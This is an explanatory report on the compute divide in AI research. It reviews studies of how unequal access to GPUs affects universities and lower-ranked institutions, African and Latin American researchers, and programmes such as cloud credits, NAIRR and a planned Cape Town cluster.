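# The compute divide: how unequal access to computing power limits AI researchers outside wealthy institutions and countries

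## What is the compute divide, and what did Ahmed and Wahed find?

The compute divide is unequal access to computing power among the people and institutions that research artificial intelligence. Researchers call the processing power they use to train, run and study AI models "compute". Nur Ahmed (Western University, Canada) and Muntasir Wahed (Virginia Tech, United States) named the divide in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of who publishes at the leading computer science conferences.

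Training a model takes far more computing power than using it once. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds examples through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights, which is why many groups can run models they could never have trained. Both training and running a model consist mostly of simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally best known for their use in video games, suit this work much better than ordinary processors because they do thousands of these calculations at once.

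In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, an annual test of how well programs recognise objects in photographs, with AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs. Neural networks were already decades old, but deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, then became the field's leading method. According to OpenAI estimates that Ahmed and Wahed cite, the compute used to train the best-known models doubled every two years until 2011 and every 3.4 months from 2012.

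The term now covers gaps between technology firms and universities, between richer and poorer universities, and between countries. Allen and Taufer compared 146 leading American research universities in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) and found median spending on computing research of $14.9 million, but only $6.1 million in the states that a federal programme helps to compete for grants. The gap between countries is the widest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes the same concentration in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

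### The argument and the data

Ahmed and Wahed start from a simple model in which research output depends on knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. More of any one of these raises output, other things being equal. An institution that lacks an input can borrow it by collaborating with someone who has it. So if a field comes to depend on expensive equipment, the institutions that have it, or whose partners do, should pull ahead. Earlier economists had documented the reverse case, in which Bitnet, an early version of the internet, made collaboration easier and mid-ranked universities gained more from it than elite ones did.

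To test the prediction, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, and the other 47 covered subjects such as cryptography, databases and software engineering. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group. The groups were 46 large technology firms from the *Fortune* Global 500 list and several bands of universities in the QS World University Rankings. A paper by a Google researcher and a professor at a top-50 university therefore counts once for the firms and once for the elite universities.

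Ahmed and Wahed used the generalized synthetic control method to estimate what AI conferences would have looked like after 2012 without the ImageNet result. A before-and-after comparison would prove little, because publishing habits change anyway. The usual remedy is to compare the change at AI conferences with the change elsewhere, but this works only if both would have moved in parallel without the 2012 shock, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. Their method extracts common trends from the 47 conferences outside AI and uses the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference followed each trend. Assuming those relationships would have held, the same trends after 2012 give a projection for each AI conference, called the counterfactual. The effect is the actual number of papers minus the projected number, averaged over the ten AI conferences and the years after 2012.

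The calculation also adjusts for the total number of papers at each conference each year, so a negative effect means that group had fewer papers than expected at a conference of that size.

### Who gained and who lost

Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology firms published 44.5 more papers per conference per year than the counterfactual, and universities in the top 50 published 40.2 more. They found no clear effect for universities ranked 51–200. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14.3 fewer papers according to the results table, though one passage in the text gives 8, and those ranked 301–500 published 5.6 fewer.

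Ahmed and Wahed then repeated the estimate in three ways. First, they split the credit for each paper among its authors and their affiliations, so that a group with one author out of four no longer received full credit. Second, they replaced the QS ranking with the US News ranking. Third, they used the 2011 QS ranking, because the rise of deep learning could have changed universities' positions in the 2018 ranking.

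| Group | Main estimate | Split by author | US News 2018 | QS 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 | – | – |
| Universities 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 | +36.9 |
| Universities 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 | +6.4 | −6.1* |
| Universities 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 | −7.1* | −5.1* |
| Universities 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 | −13.9 |
| Universities 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2* | −6.4 |

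*Papers per conference per year, relative to the counterfactual. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.*

The gain at the top and the loss at ranks 201–300 appear in every version of the analysis. The loss at ranks 301–500 is less certain because it is not statistically significant under the US News ranking. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors halves the gains of the firms and the elite universities, which suggests that many of the extra papers were joint work. It also turns the results negative for ranks 51–200, which include universities that most people would consider quite good.

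Separate estimates of collaboration are consistent with this. Papers by firms alone rose by only about 8 per conference per year, while papers that firms wrote with universities rose by 41. About 26 of the additional joint papers involved top-50 universities, compared with 4 for all the universities ranked 301–500. Ahmed and Wahed argue that firms and elite universities each had what the other lacked. The firms had compute and private datasets, and the elite universities had scientists who knew how to make deep learning work, while universities with neither had little to offer a partner.

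Ahmed and Wahed write that universities ranked 301–500 published 25% fewer papers than the counterfactual, but they calculate this with a poor denominator. They divide the shortfall of 5.6 by the group's average of 22 papers per conference per year, which covers all 57 conferences, AI and non-AI, and all years since 2000. The calculation needs the number of papers these universities would have had at AI conferences after 2012, which that average doesn't provide. The same division for ranks 201–300 (14.3 over an average of 20) would give a loss of about 72%, which is hard to believe.

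A shortfall of 14.3 papers at each of ten conferences comes to about 143 papers a year, or between one and two per university when spread over a hundred universities. For the 200 universities ranked 301–500, the shortfall is roughly one paper per university every three or four years. These figures are rough because some of the conferences met only every second year. Losing one paper a year is serious for a department that places two or three at such venues, but it is much milder than exclusion from the field.

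Ahmed and Wahed's phrase "crowded out" doesn't necessarily mean that these universities published less than before. Their estimates imply that when a conference grows by 200 papers, universities ranked 201–300 would ordinarily gain about 25 of them. Losing 14.3 of those would still leave them with about 11 more papers than before. AI conferences grew very fast in the 2010s, so a group's share of papers could fall even as it published more.

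### Was compute the cause?

Ahmed and Wahed ran two kinds of placebo test, in which they looked for an effect where none should exist. First they treated two software engineering conferences as if the ImageNet shock had affected them, and found no change in the presence of large technology firms. Then they pretended the shock had come in 2009, and again found no effect. Both results make it more likely that something did happen to AI in 2012. However, they report these tests only for technology firms, not for the universities ranked 201–500, whose losses are the more contested half of the argument.

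A bigger problem is that the method measures the effect of everything that set AI apart from the rest of computer science after 2012, and compute was only part of that. Firms also spent heavily on datasets and people. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* treats data, talent and computing power as separate inputs and finds industry ahead in all three, probably because it has much more money to invest. A university that lost its deep learning specialists would publish less at NeurIPS even if it had plenty of GPUs.

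Ahmed and Wahed offer two further pieces of evidence meant to isolate the effect of compute. For the first, they took OpenAI's estimate of the compute used to train each year's best-known models and tested whether it correlated with the number of papers each group published at AI conferences after 2012. More compute was associated with many more papers from firms, slightly more from top-50 universities, and fewer from universities ranked below 100. But the measure is a single figure per year for the whole field, so it doesn't show how many GPUs any university had. Ahmed and Wahed also acknowledge in a footnote that it is a proxy for available compute, which an organisation may not need or be able to use. Salaries for AI researchers were rising over the same years, and using them in place of compute might give much the same result.

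Ahmed and Wahed also analyzed the words in the abstracts of papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. The standard measure they used, TF-IDF, gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one text and rare in the others. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" scored highest among the large technology firms. References to GPUs were more prominent at firms and top-50 universities than at universities ranked 301–500, where older methods that need less computing power, such as support vector machines, had more weight. Authors at the lower-ranked universities also wrote more about how much computation methods require. A similar analysis of NeurIPS papers gave similar results.

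This is the most direct sign of a compute shortage in the study, because researchers who worry about the cost of computation in their abstracts are presumably constrained by it. But a group might also stay with support vector machines because nobody in the department was trained in anything else. Ahmed and Wahed write in their abstract that the divergence is "driven by access to computing power", but in their introduction they attribute it to compute only "in part", which is the claim their evidence supports.

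The pattern of losses also raises a doubt. Ahmed and Wahed conclude that the divergence grows as one goes down the ranking, but in their main estimate the universities ranked 201–300 lost more than twice as much as those ranked 301–500, even though the lower band contains twice as many universities and had published slightly more papers per conference in total. If a lack of compute fully explained the losses, the poorest departments should have lost the most. Perhaps they had never competed in the expensive parts of AI, but the data are not enough to tell.

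Ahmed and Wahed name two limitations of their study. The first is that it covers only the top venues. They reply that these venues set the direction of computer science research, so absence from them matters even to someone who publishes elsewhere, which seems fair. The second is that the estimates for firms in later years may be too high. If a firm moved its researchers from, say, databases into AI, it would publish fewer papers at the comparison conferences and more at the AI ones, and both changes would widen the gap. Ahmed and Wahed respond that firms have been cutting back on published research in general, so a rise in AI goes against the trend. This does not really resolve the problem, because a decline outside AI is just what one would see if firms were shifting researchers into it.

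The study sorts universities by rank, not by country, so it gives no estimate for Africa, Latin America or any other region. It does look at two groups of American institutions. Over twenty years, historically Black colleges and universities produced 260 papers at the AI conferences and Hispanic-serving institutions produced 2,913, which together is fewer than Microsoft's 3,302. But the analysis found no discernible effect of 2012 on the historically Black institutions, whose presence had been tiny all along. Affiliation is also an imperfect guide to influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 AI papers, points out that earlier work relied on where authors were employed and did not trace who paid for the research. A university paper that Google funded but did not co-author counts as purely academic in Ahmed and Wahed's data.

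When the study appeared, Ahmed told Axios in *Inequality grows in AI research* that "we're seeing less diversity over time" in the field. The evidence is good that the institutions at the top conferences were less diverse than one would have expected. Ahmed and Wahed suggested that governments might have to intervene, for example with a national research cloud.

### From lower-ranked universities to universities in general

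In 2023 Ahmed and Wahed wrote about the subject again, with Neil Thompson of MIT, in a *Science* article that MIT IDE announced in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. They were now less concerned with lower-ranked universities than with academia as a whole. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics being priced out of AI, which had been a worry, was "in fact happening".

The article tracks trends and does not estimate what would have happened under other conditions. According to Brookings' summary of the findings, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, and size is a reasonable but crude proxy for the compute a model needs. Canadian data provide a more direct measure. Academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform has grown 25-fold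 since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, roughly what US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021.

The share of papers at the ten leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, which still left more than 60% with none. Industry's share of the largest models rose much further, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 standard benchmarks, firms (alone or with universities) had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. Universities therefore still published widely but had almost stopped building the largest models, where compute matters most. Ahmed and Wahed worry that this also leaves people outside industry poorly placed to examine what it builds.

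Newer figures show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Another five came from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations, and one from academia alone. For 2024, Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and academia produced none. The data for 2026 are still incomplete.

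All these counts of notable models come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group whose staff select the models by hand. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify as notable through heavy citation, wide use, historical importance or state-of-the-art performance. It can also qualify if training it cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Industry's share therefore partly reflects who spends the most. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only if academia and industry each supply at least 30% of its authors, so one professor on a large company team is not enough.

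## How far does a shortage of compute limit researchers?

The best evidence that compute is not the main obstacle comes from a survey of AI researchers in the United States. In mid-2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked more than 500 of them what held their work back (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). More than half (52%) said that if their current project's budget doubled, they would spend the extra money first on researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

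When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and only 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

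In a survey run by CSET, a Georgetown University centre, Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry staff in the GPU-hours that their most demanding project took (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). But an hour on a gaming card counts the same as an hour on a data-centre chip several times as fast, so projects with equal GPU-hours can use different amounts of compute. Academics more often said that their needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years. They were not significantly more worried than industry staff about the next decade, and according to CSET, most did not name compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

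Researchers who already used a lot of compute, especially academics, worried the most. Everyone else may have enough, but people also adapt to what they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Someone who does this will truthfully answer that compute doesn't hold up their projects, even though it has influenced what they study. Answers to the budget question could also understate the shortage. Among the academics, 82% used machines on their own premises. The institution had often already paid for these machines, so these academics had less reason to spend a project's money on compute, even if the queue was long.

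The survey is also old for this field, as it took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks, rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Gelles and colleagues noted that work on such models needed a lot of compute, but thought that it concerned a small minority of researchers.

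Their sample also consisted mostly of people already in the field. They drew it from 27,172 authors with American affiliations who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, and from 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. A student who gave up on AI for lack of a GPU would be on neither list. They invited people from universities of every rank but did not compare the answers by rank, so the survey doesn't test Ahmed and Wahed's claim that lower-ranked universities fell behind.

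### What academics have, and what they can train with it

A smaller survey had gloomier results. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics in April 2024 what hardware they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Allen and Taufer still relied on the GPU and cloud-budget figures in November 2026, but only 50 people at 35 institutions had answered. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and researchers who were short of GPUs were probably keener to reply.

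Respondents' comments suggest that conditions vary widely. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a cluster of 10,000 H100s, then the newest data-centre GPU. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer. Some respondents waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of the respondents' institutions, nobody could spread one job over several machines, which rules out larger models regardless of how many GPUs the institution has.

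Owning hardware is usually cheaper than renting it in the cloud, so the missing cloud budgets are less worrying than they seem. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s (the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100) costs less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train published models on such hardware. They timed a few training steps for each model on different sets of GPUs, then multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100 GPUs with ordinary settings, the same training would take 41 days. Better software settings, which save memory or speed up the calculations without changing the training recipe, would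 cut this to 18 days.

| Pythia model (number of weights) | 4 RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

*Days of training with the best settings that Khandelwal and colleagues found.*

An academic who is willing to wait can train a model with a billion weights from scratch on four A100s, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. A model seven times larger would occupy the same GPUs for almost six months. Newer models are also trained on more text. OLMo-1B is about the same size as Pythia-1B, but its developers used ten times as much data, so training it on four A100s would also take roughly six months.

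How much a shortage of compute matters depends on the work. Most respondents used their GPUs to run existing models, train small ones or fine-tune existing ones, which means training them a little further on new data. Only 17% had pre-trained even small language or vision models (under a billion weights), which means training them from scratch on large datasets. Most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

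### The evidence from published papers

Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 and found that the median paper used four GPUs, the same number available to the typical respondent in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey. Four GPUs may be enough for most good questions about these models, or researchers may be choosing questions that four GPUs can answer. The mix of topics fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Nearly half of the papers were about running finished models. Only 13% were about pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

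The median is also less reliable than the number of papers suggests, because only about 17% of them state how many GPUs the work took. Hao and colleagues asked some of the first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the answer with the published figure. In 46% of these cases the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments that they left out of the paper. Even so, most of the authors surveyed had used between one and eight GPUs.

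In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined whether more hardware brings more recognition, using 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's GPU capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's top speed. They could do this only for the 5,360 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs. Papers with industry authors tended to report more capability, which is hard to reconcile with the equal GPU-hours that Gelles and colleagues found.

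From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing capability accounted for 84–90% of all reported capability but only 27–32% of citations. Their share of citations would be about 20% if hardware and citations were unrelated, so they had some advantage, but it was much smaller than the difference in equipment. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others.

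Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference and the number of authors and organisations. A tenfold rise in capability was associated with a gain of 3.5 percentile points in citations. Suppose a team using 8 GPUs publishes a paper that gets more citations than 50% of comparable papers. A paper from a team using 80 GPUs of the same type would be expected to get more than about 53.5%. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 8 GPUs to 16 would add only about one point. Including capability alongside the other factors explained just 0.4% more of the variation in citation rank.

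The advantage looks bigger in raw citations, probably because a few extremely popular papers weigh heavily in a citation count but barely affect an average of ranks. In another model, Chen and colleagues found that the same tenfold rise went with 61% more expected citations. But when they used citation percentiles from a different database, the gain shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

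These estimates may understate how much compute matters. Eight GPUs count the same whether a team used them for an afternoon or for three months, and such imprecision usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Comparing papers within a topic also leaves out researchers who moved to a less popular topic because the popular one was too expensive. And researchers who query a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, although their work depends on many. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results show an association, which may have other causes.

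More importantly, published papers leave out the projects that nobody could start. If ten groups each plan a project that needs 64 GPUs and only two can get them, the other eight projects won't appear in either dataset. Acceptance also distorts the data if papers with small experiments have to be unusually clever to get past reviewers. The ones that do will attract plenty of citations, and having few GPUs will seem harmless. One respondent to Gelles and colleagues' survey complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments" when researchers lack the compute to run more. Hao and colleagues looked for this at ICLR, the only conference in their study that releases its rejected papers. Rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the GPU counts of accepted and rejected papers overlapped almost completely. This is mildly reassuring about reviewers, but the comparison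 still leaves out projects that never started.

### Africa and Latin America

These studies reveal little about Africa or Latin America, where one would expect the shortage to be worst. The regions' own research meetings are an obvious place to look for evidence. The Deep Learning Indaba has brought together African AI researchers and students in most years since 2017. Its organisers' main goal, according to *Bridging the Gap in Africa's AI Landscape* (2025), is to address the underrepresentation of African voices in AI. In August 2025, 988 of the 2,974 applicants attended the meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. The Indaba also gives grants of about $2,000 each to smaller national meetings, 44 of which took place that year.

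The organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba have written little about compute. Their *Urunana Impact Report* (2025) mentions computing infrastructure in a list of workshop topics. It also summarises a paper by Hussen and colleagues, which found that current language models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages and attributed this partly to the high cost of training. Microsoft Research (2025) lists "Advanced Compute" among the themes of the same meeting, but this covered quantum computers and experimental chips, not the ordinary GPUs that students need. The Indaba's report on 2024 mentions Google Cloud credits as prizes in a project competition.

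The organisers' accounts of what African researchers lack are mainly about isolation and a shortage of experienced supervisors. The organisers also want more money for the national meetings, three of which fell through in 2024 because of funding and organisational problems. This resembles the American survey, in which respondents put people ahead of compute. But these accounts come from reports to donors by an organisation that runs training and mentoring, so they naturally emphasise those needs. The newer African Compute Initiative, which held its first workshop at the University of Cape Town, focuses mainly on compute.

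Khipu, Latin America's counterpart to the Indaba, has met roughly every two years since 2019, and its organisers say more than 1,200 students and researchers trained at its first four meetings. Their descriptions of Khipu's mission and its 2025 meeting in Santiago do not mention compute, though speakers may well have raised it. The available evidence from the region is anecdotal. For example, Lelapa AI, an African AI company, describes an Argentine professor who ran one of the country's "most advanced" AI centres from a converted classroom full of ageing servers.

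A widely quoted figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post published by the United Nations Development Programme and written by the heads of two African AI organisations (Tsado and Lee, 2024). They analysed 11,000 users of Zindi, a data science competition platform that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs on their own premises, and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, usually with credits or investors' money. The remaining 95% worked on ordinary laptops or used Google Colab, a free service that offers some access to GPUs but restricts how people use it.

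The headline goes further than this, because Tsado and Lee counted who had dependable access to a GPU, not who had as much computing power as they needed. Many people who enter data science competitions are presumably learners, who can do a lot with a laptop and Colab. But most of the 4% could afford only about $1,000 a month, which Tsado and Lee consider too little, so by their account fewer than 5% have what they need. They don't explain how they sorted the users, and Zindi's members may not be typical of African researchers. They were also seeking investment in GPU clusters in Africa, which gave them a reason to prefer a striking number. Even if the true share were three or four times higher, though, the large majority would have no dependable access to a GPU.

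Tsado and Lee's prices are inconsistent. They write that $1,000 a month buys roughly two hours a day on an A100 GPU, or about $17 an hour, but later put five hours a day at roughly $5,000 a month, or about $33 an hour for the same chip. Khandelwal and colleagues' price for a five-year reservation works out at about $15 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, or less than $2 per GPU. Tsado and Lee may have mistaken the price of a whole machine for that of a single GPU. A small start-up can't commit for five years and will pay more than $2 for a short rental, but $17 looks several times too high.

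The error affects estimates of what researchers can do. Pythia-1B would need 72 days of continuous training on a single A100, or about 1,730 hours. At two hours a day, this would take more than two years. At $2 an hour, a budget of $1,000 a month would buy 500 hours a month, and the training would take about three and a half months. That is slow and expensive for a small model, but a determined group could manage it. Tsado and Lee also claim that a start-up in a rich country can adjust its model every 30 minutes while an African one may wait up to six days, but they don't explain how they arrived at either figure.

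Price is only part of the difficulty. People who own GPUs also have to pay for the electricity to run them. According to Tsado and Lee, Africans who use donated cloud credits rarely get the newer GPUs, and often have to wait until users where the machines are located, such as the United States, have finished work for the day. If all the hardware is abroad, few people on the continent learn to install and run it. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, also describes limited data centre capacity and high compute costs in sub-Saharan Africa. Import duties and difficulty paying foreign providers may matter too, but Tsado and Lee mention neither. In 2025, the Indaba's participants mentioned connectivity only when asking for more reliable Wi-Fi at the tutorials.

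## Do cloud credits and shared clusters close the gap?

A researcher who can't afford GPUs can ask a cloud provider for credits, ask an AI laboratory for free use of its models, or apply for time on a shared government or university cluster. These options help some people, but the awards are often small or short, and in the United States the universities that already do the most research have taken most of the shared computer time.

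### Cloud credits and free seats

Google's research credits are typical of cloud programmes. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, a professor or postdoctoral researcher can receive one award of up to $5,000, and a PhD student up to $1,000 a year. Master's students can't apply. Applicants submit a research proposal and a cost estimate, and usually wait six to eight weeks for a decision.

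Applicants must also work at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute in a country on Google's list. People elsewhere can only register their interest. Under Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, recipients must activate the credit within 60 days of the project's start date, and any unspent credit expires 365 days after they redeem it.

*Take the Train*, a 2025 study of AI computing in sub-Saharan Africa by Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, lists Google's price for an A100 at about $1.57 an hour if Google may interrupt the job. At that price, $5,000 buys about 3,200 hours, enough to train Pythia-1B once with some left over for mistakes, but less than half of what the 2.8-billion-weight version needs. A PhD student's $1,000 would cover just over a third of the smaller run. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computing, so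 the credit is useful for many projects. Google tells applicants that it is seed funding and "not designed to fully fund research". Continuing after the credit runs out is difficult, since most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget.

AI laboratories instead give researchers access to their models, through free seats and API credits. A seat is an account for one person, and API credits pay for requests that a researcher's own software sends to a model. Neither includes the model's weights or GPUs for training another model. According to *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific research groups. Its team plan for scientists lasts 365 days, as do the credits from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Anthropic also gives API credits to outside researchers, but its public terms don't state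 how long they last.

### From award to permission

A researcher who wins seats or credits must still follow the university's rules on purchasing, data security and student participation. Lavinda, a chemist, uses the term "authorization gap" for cases where a researcher has been awarded AI access but doesn't have the institution's permission to use it for the intended research. The researcher may be waiting for a decision or need extra approvals, or nobody may be responsible for deciding. Award counts don't show this gap because the company counts seats as awarded whether or not anyone is allowed to use them.

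Lavinda began with a different suspicion, that access programmes hide institutional requirements from applicants. To test this, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that were open to academic or nonprofit researchers and explicitly offered AI models or computing for AI. AI laboratories ran six of the ten, universities or consortia three, and a public agency one. Lavinda excluded Google's and Amazon's cloud credits because the saved pages did not mention AI. Lavinda then coded each programme's terms twice with an AI model's help, and neither pass had access to the other's results.

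The ten programmes had fewer hidden requirements than suspected. Both passes found only three, and nine programmes stated who could apply. Five accepted only certain types of institution. The terms were vaguer about what happens after an award. Six programmes gave no duration, and between five and seven, depending on the pass, did not state who was responsible for how people used the access. Seven reported no measure of use or results. An eighth, OpenAI's programme for academics, published only general figures on how scientists use ChatGPT, not figures on its own recipients. Only the programmes at the University of Toronto and in Connecticut reported a measure of their own use or results.

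Lavinda also reports that eight or nine of the ten programmes offered no clear way to use an award without further action by the institution. This finding is much less certain, because the two passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes and nearly all of the eight or nine were marked "possible" or "unclear". Only Anthropic's team plan for scientists received a definite "yes", and only in one pass.

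The study's only case involves the same plan, under which Lavinda had received a workspace with 25 seats. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the seats to work on public data, and what approval this would need. The system generated a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university had still not replied when Lavinda published the study.

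Lavinda acknowledges that eighteen days is not long for a university, particularly in September, and that one unanswered request can't show how common the problem is. The study's only author was also the person waiting for the reply. Two passes by an AI model may agree because they make the same mistakes. The simplest counts, such as the number of programmes that state a duration, are probably right, because anyone can check them against the terms.

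The same gap could affect cloud credits. Google requires faculty members to declare that they are authorised to accept the credit and that they accept it on behalf of their institution. A university with staff who handle such agreements every week can settle this quickly. At a small college, the first applicant may have to find out who can give approval, while a one-year award runs down. Lavinda suggests inexpensive remedies. Programmes would record how many recipients start using their awards and how soon, and universities would publish who decides and how long a decision takes.

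### Public computing in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that gives researchers, teachers, students and small businesses access to computing, datasets and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. One project in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* is a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases, trained on more than 134 million images with descriptions. A $5,000 cloud credit would cover little of the computing needed for a project of that size.

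The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts more than 800 research projects, which is consistent with that total if the rest were for teaching. Even if every award had gone to the 146 leading research universities that Allen and Taufer compared, each university would have received only about six. These figures count awards and don't show how much computing each team received or used.

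The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is now making it permanent. In September, NSF announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. NSF's announcement gives no sum, but Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers, but it won't buy computers itself. The money can't fund research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR's capacity therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute. Congress had not authorised a full-scale version when NSF issued that call, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up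 to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

Earlier national systems suggest that free computer time may not reach the universities that need it most. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive American universities (R1 universities) supplied about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR and are not specific to AI. They are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the country's researchers work at R1 universities, which is presumably large.

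The two percentages are close, so the average R1 user had only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the imbalance is therefore in who uses the machines at all, and bigger allocations would do little to change that. Training and help with applications might do more, and the new centre's tasks include both. ACCESS, NSF's existing programme for sharing research computers, approves small first requests quickly and has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027.

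### A shared cluster in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town is planning a cluster for researchers across Africa, called the African Compute Initiative. In *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (March 2026), the university set a target of having it running within 12 months. It expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third, and it will hire four more technical staff. Researchers will be able to submit a job when they have a connection and collect the results later, which will help at the many African universities where internet access is unreliable.

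The £58 million often quoted alongside the project is the budget of AI for Development (AI4D), a much wider British and Canadian programme. IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds the project, lists funding of 8.4 million Canadian dollars over 36 months on its project page, *Africa Compute Initiative*. That is less than a tenth of the AI4D budget. It comes to about 28,000 Canadian dollars for each of 300 users, roughly four times Google's largest award, though some of the money is for other purposes, such as studying what researchers need.

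The cluster was still being designed in June 2026. Participants at the project's first workshop, in May, concluded that storage, technical support, training and access rules mattered as much as buying hardware. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, UCT's existing research cloud, warned that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months. He said getting it running quickly and reliably was therefore "much more important than maximum performance".

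The participants did not settle how to share the machine fairly. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, pointed out that there can be conflicts between equal shares, equal waiting times, equal access for every institution and priority for underrepresented groups. If everyone waits equally long, for example, the university that submits the most jobs gets the most computing. That would probably be Cape Town, whose own cluster already cannot meet demand.

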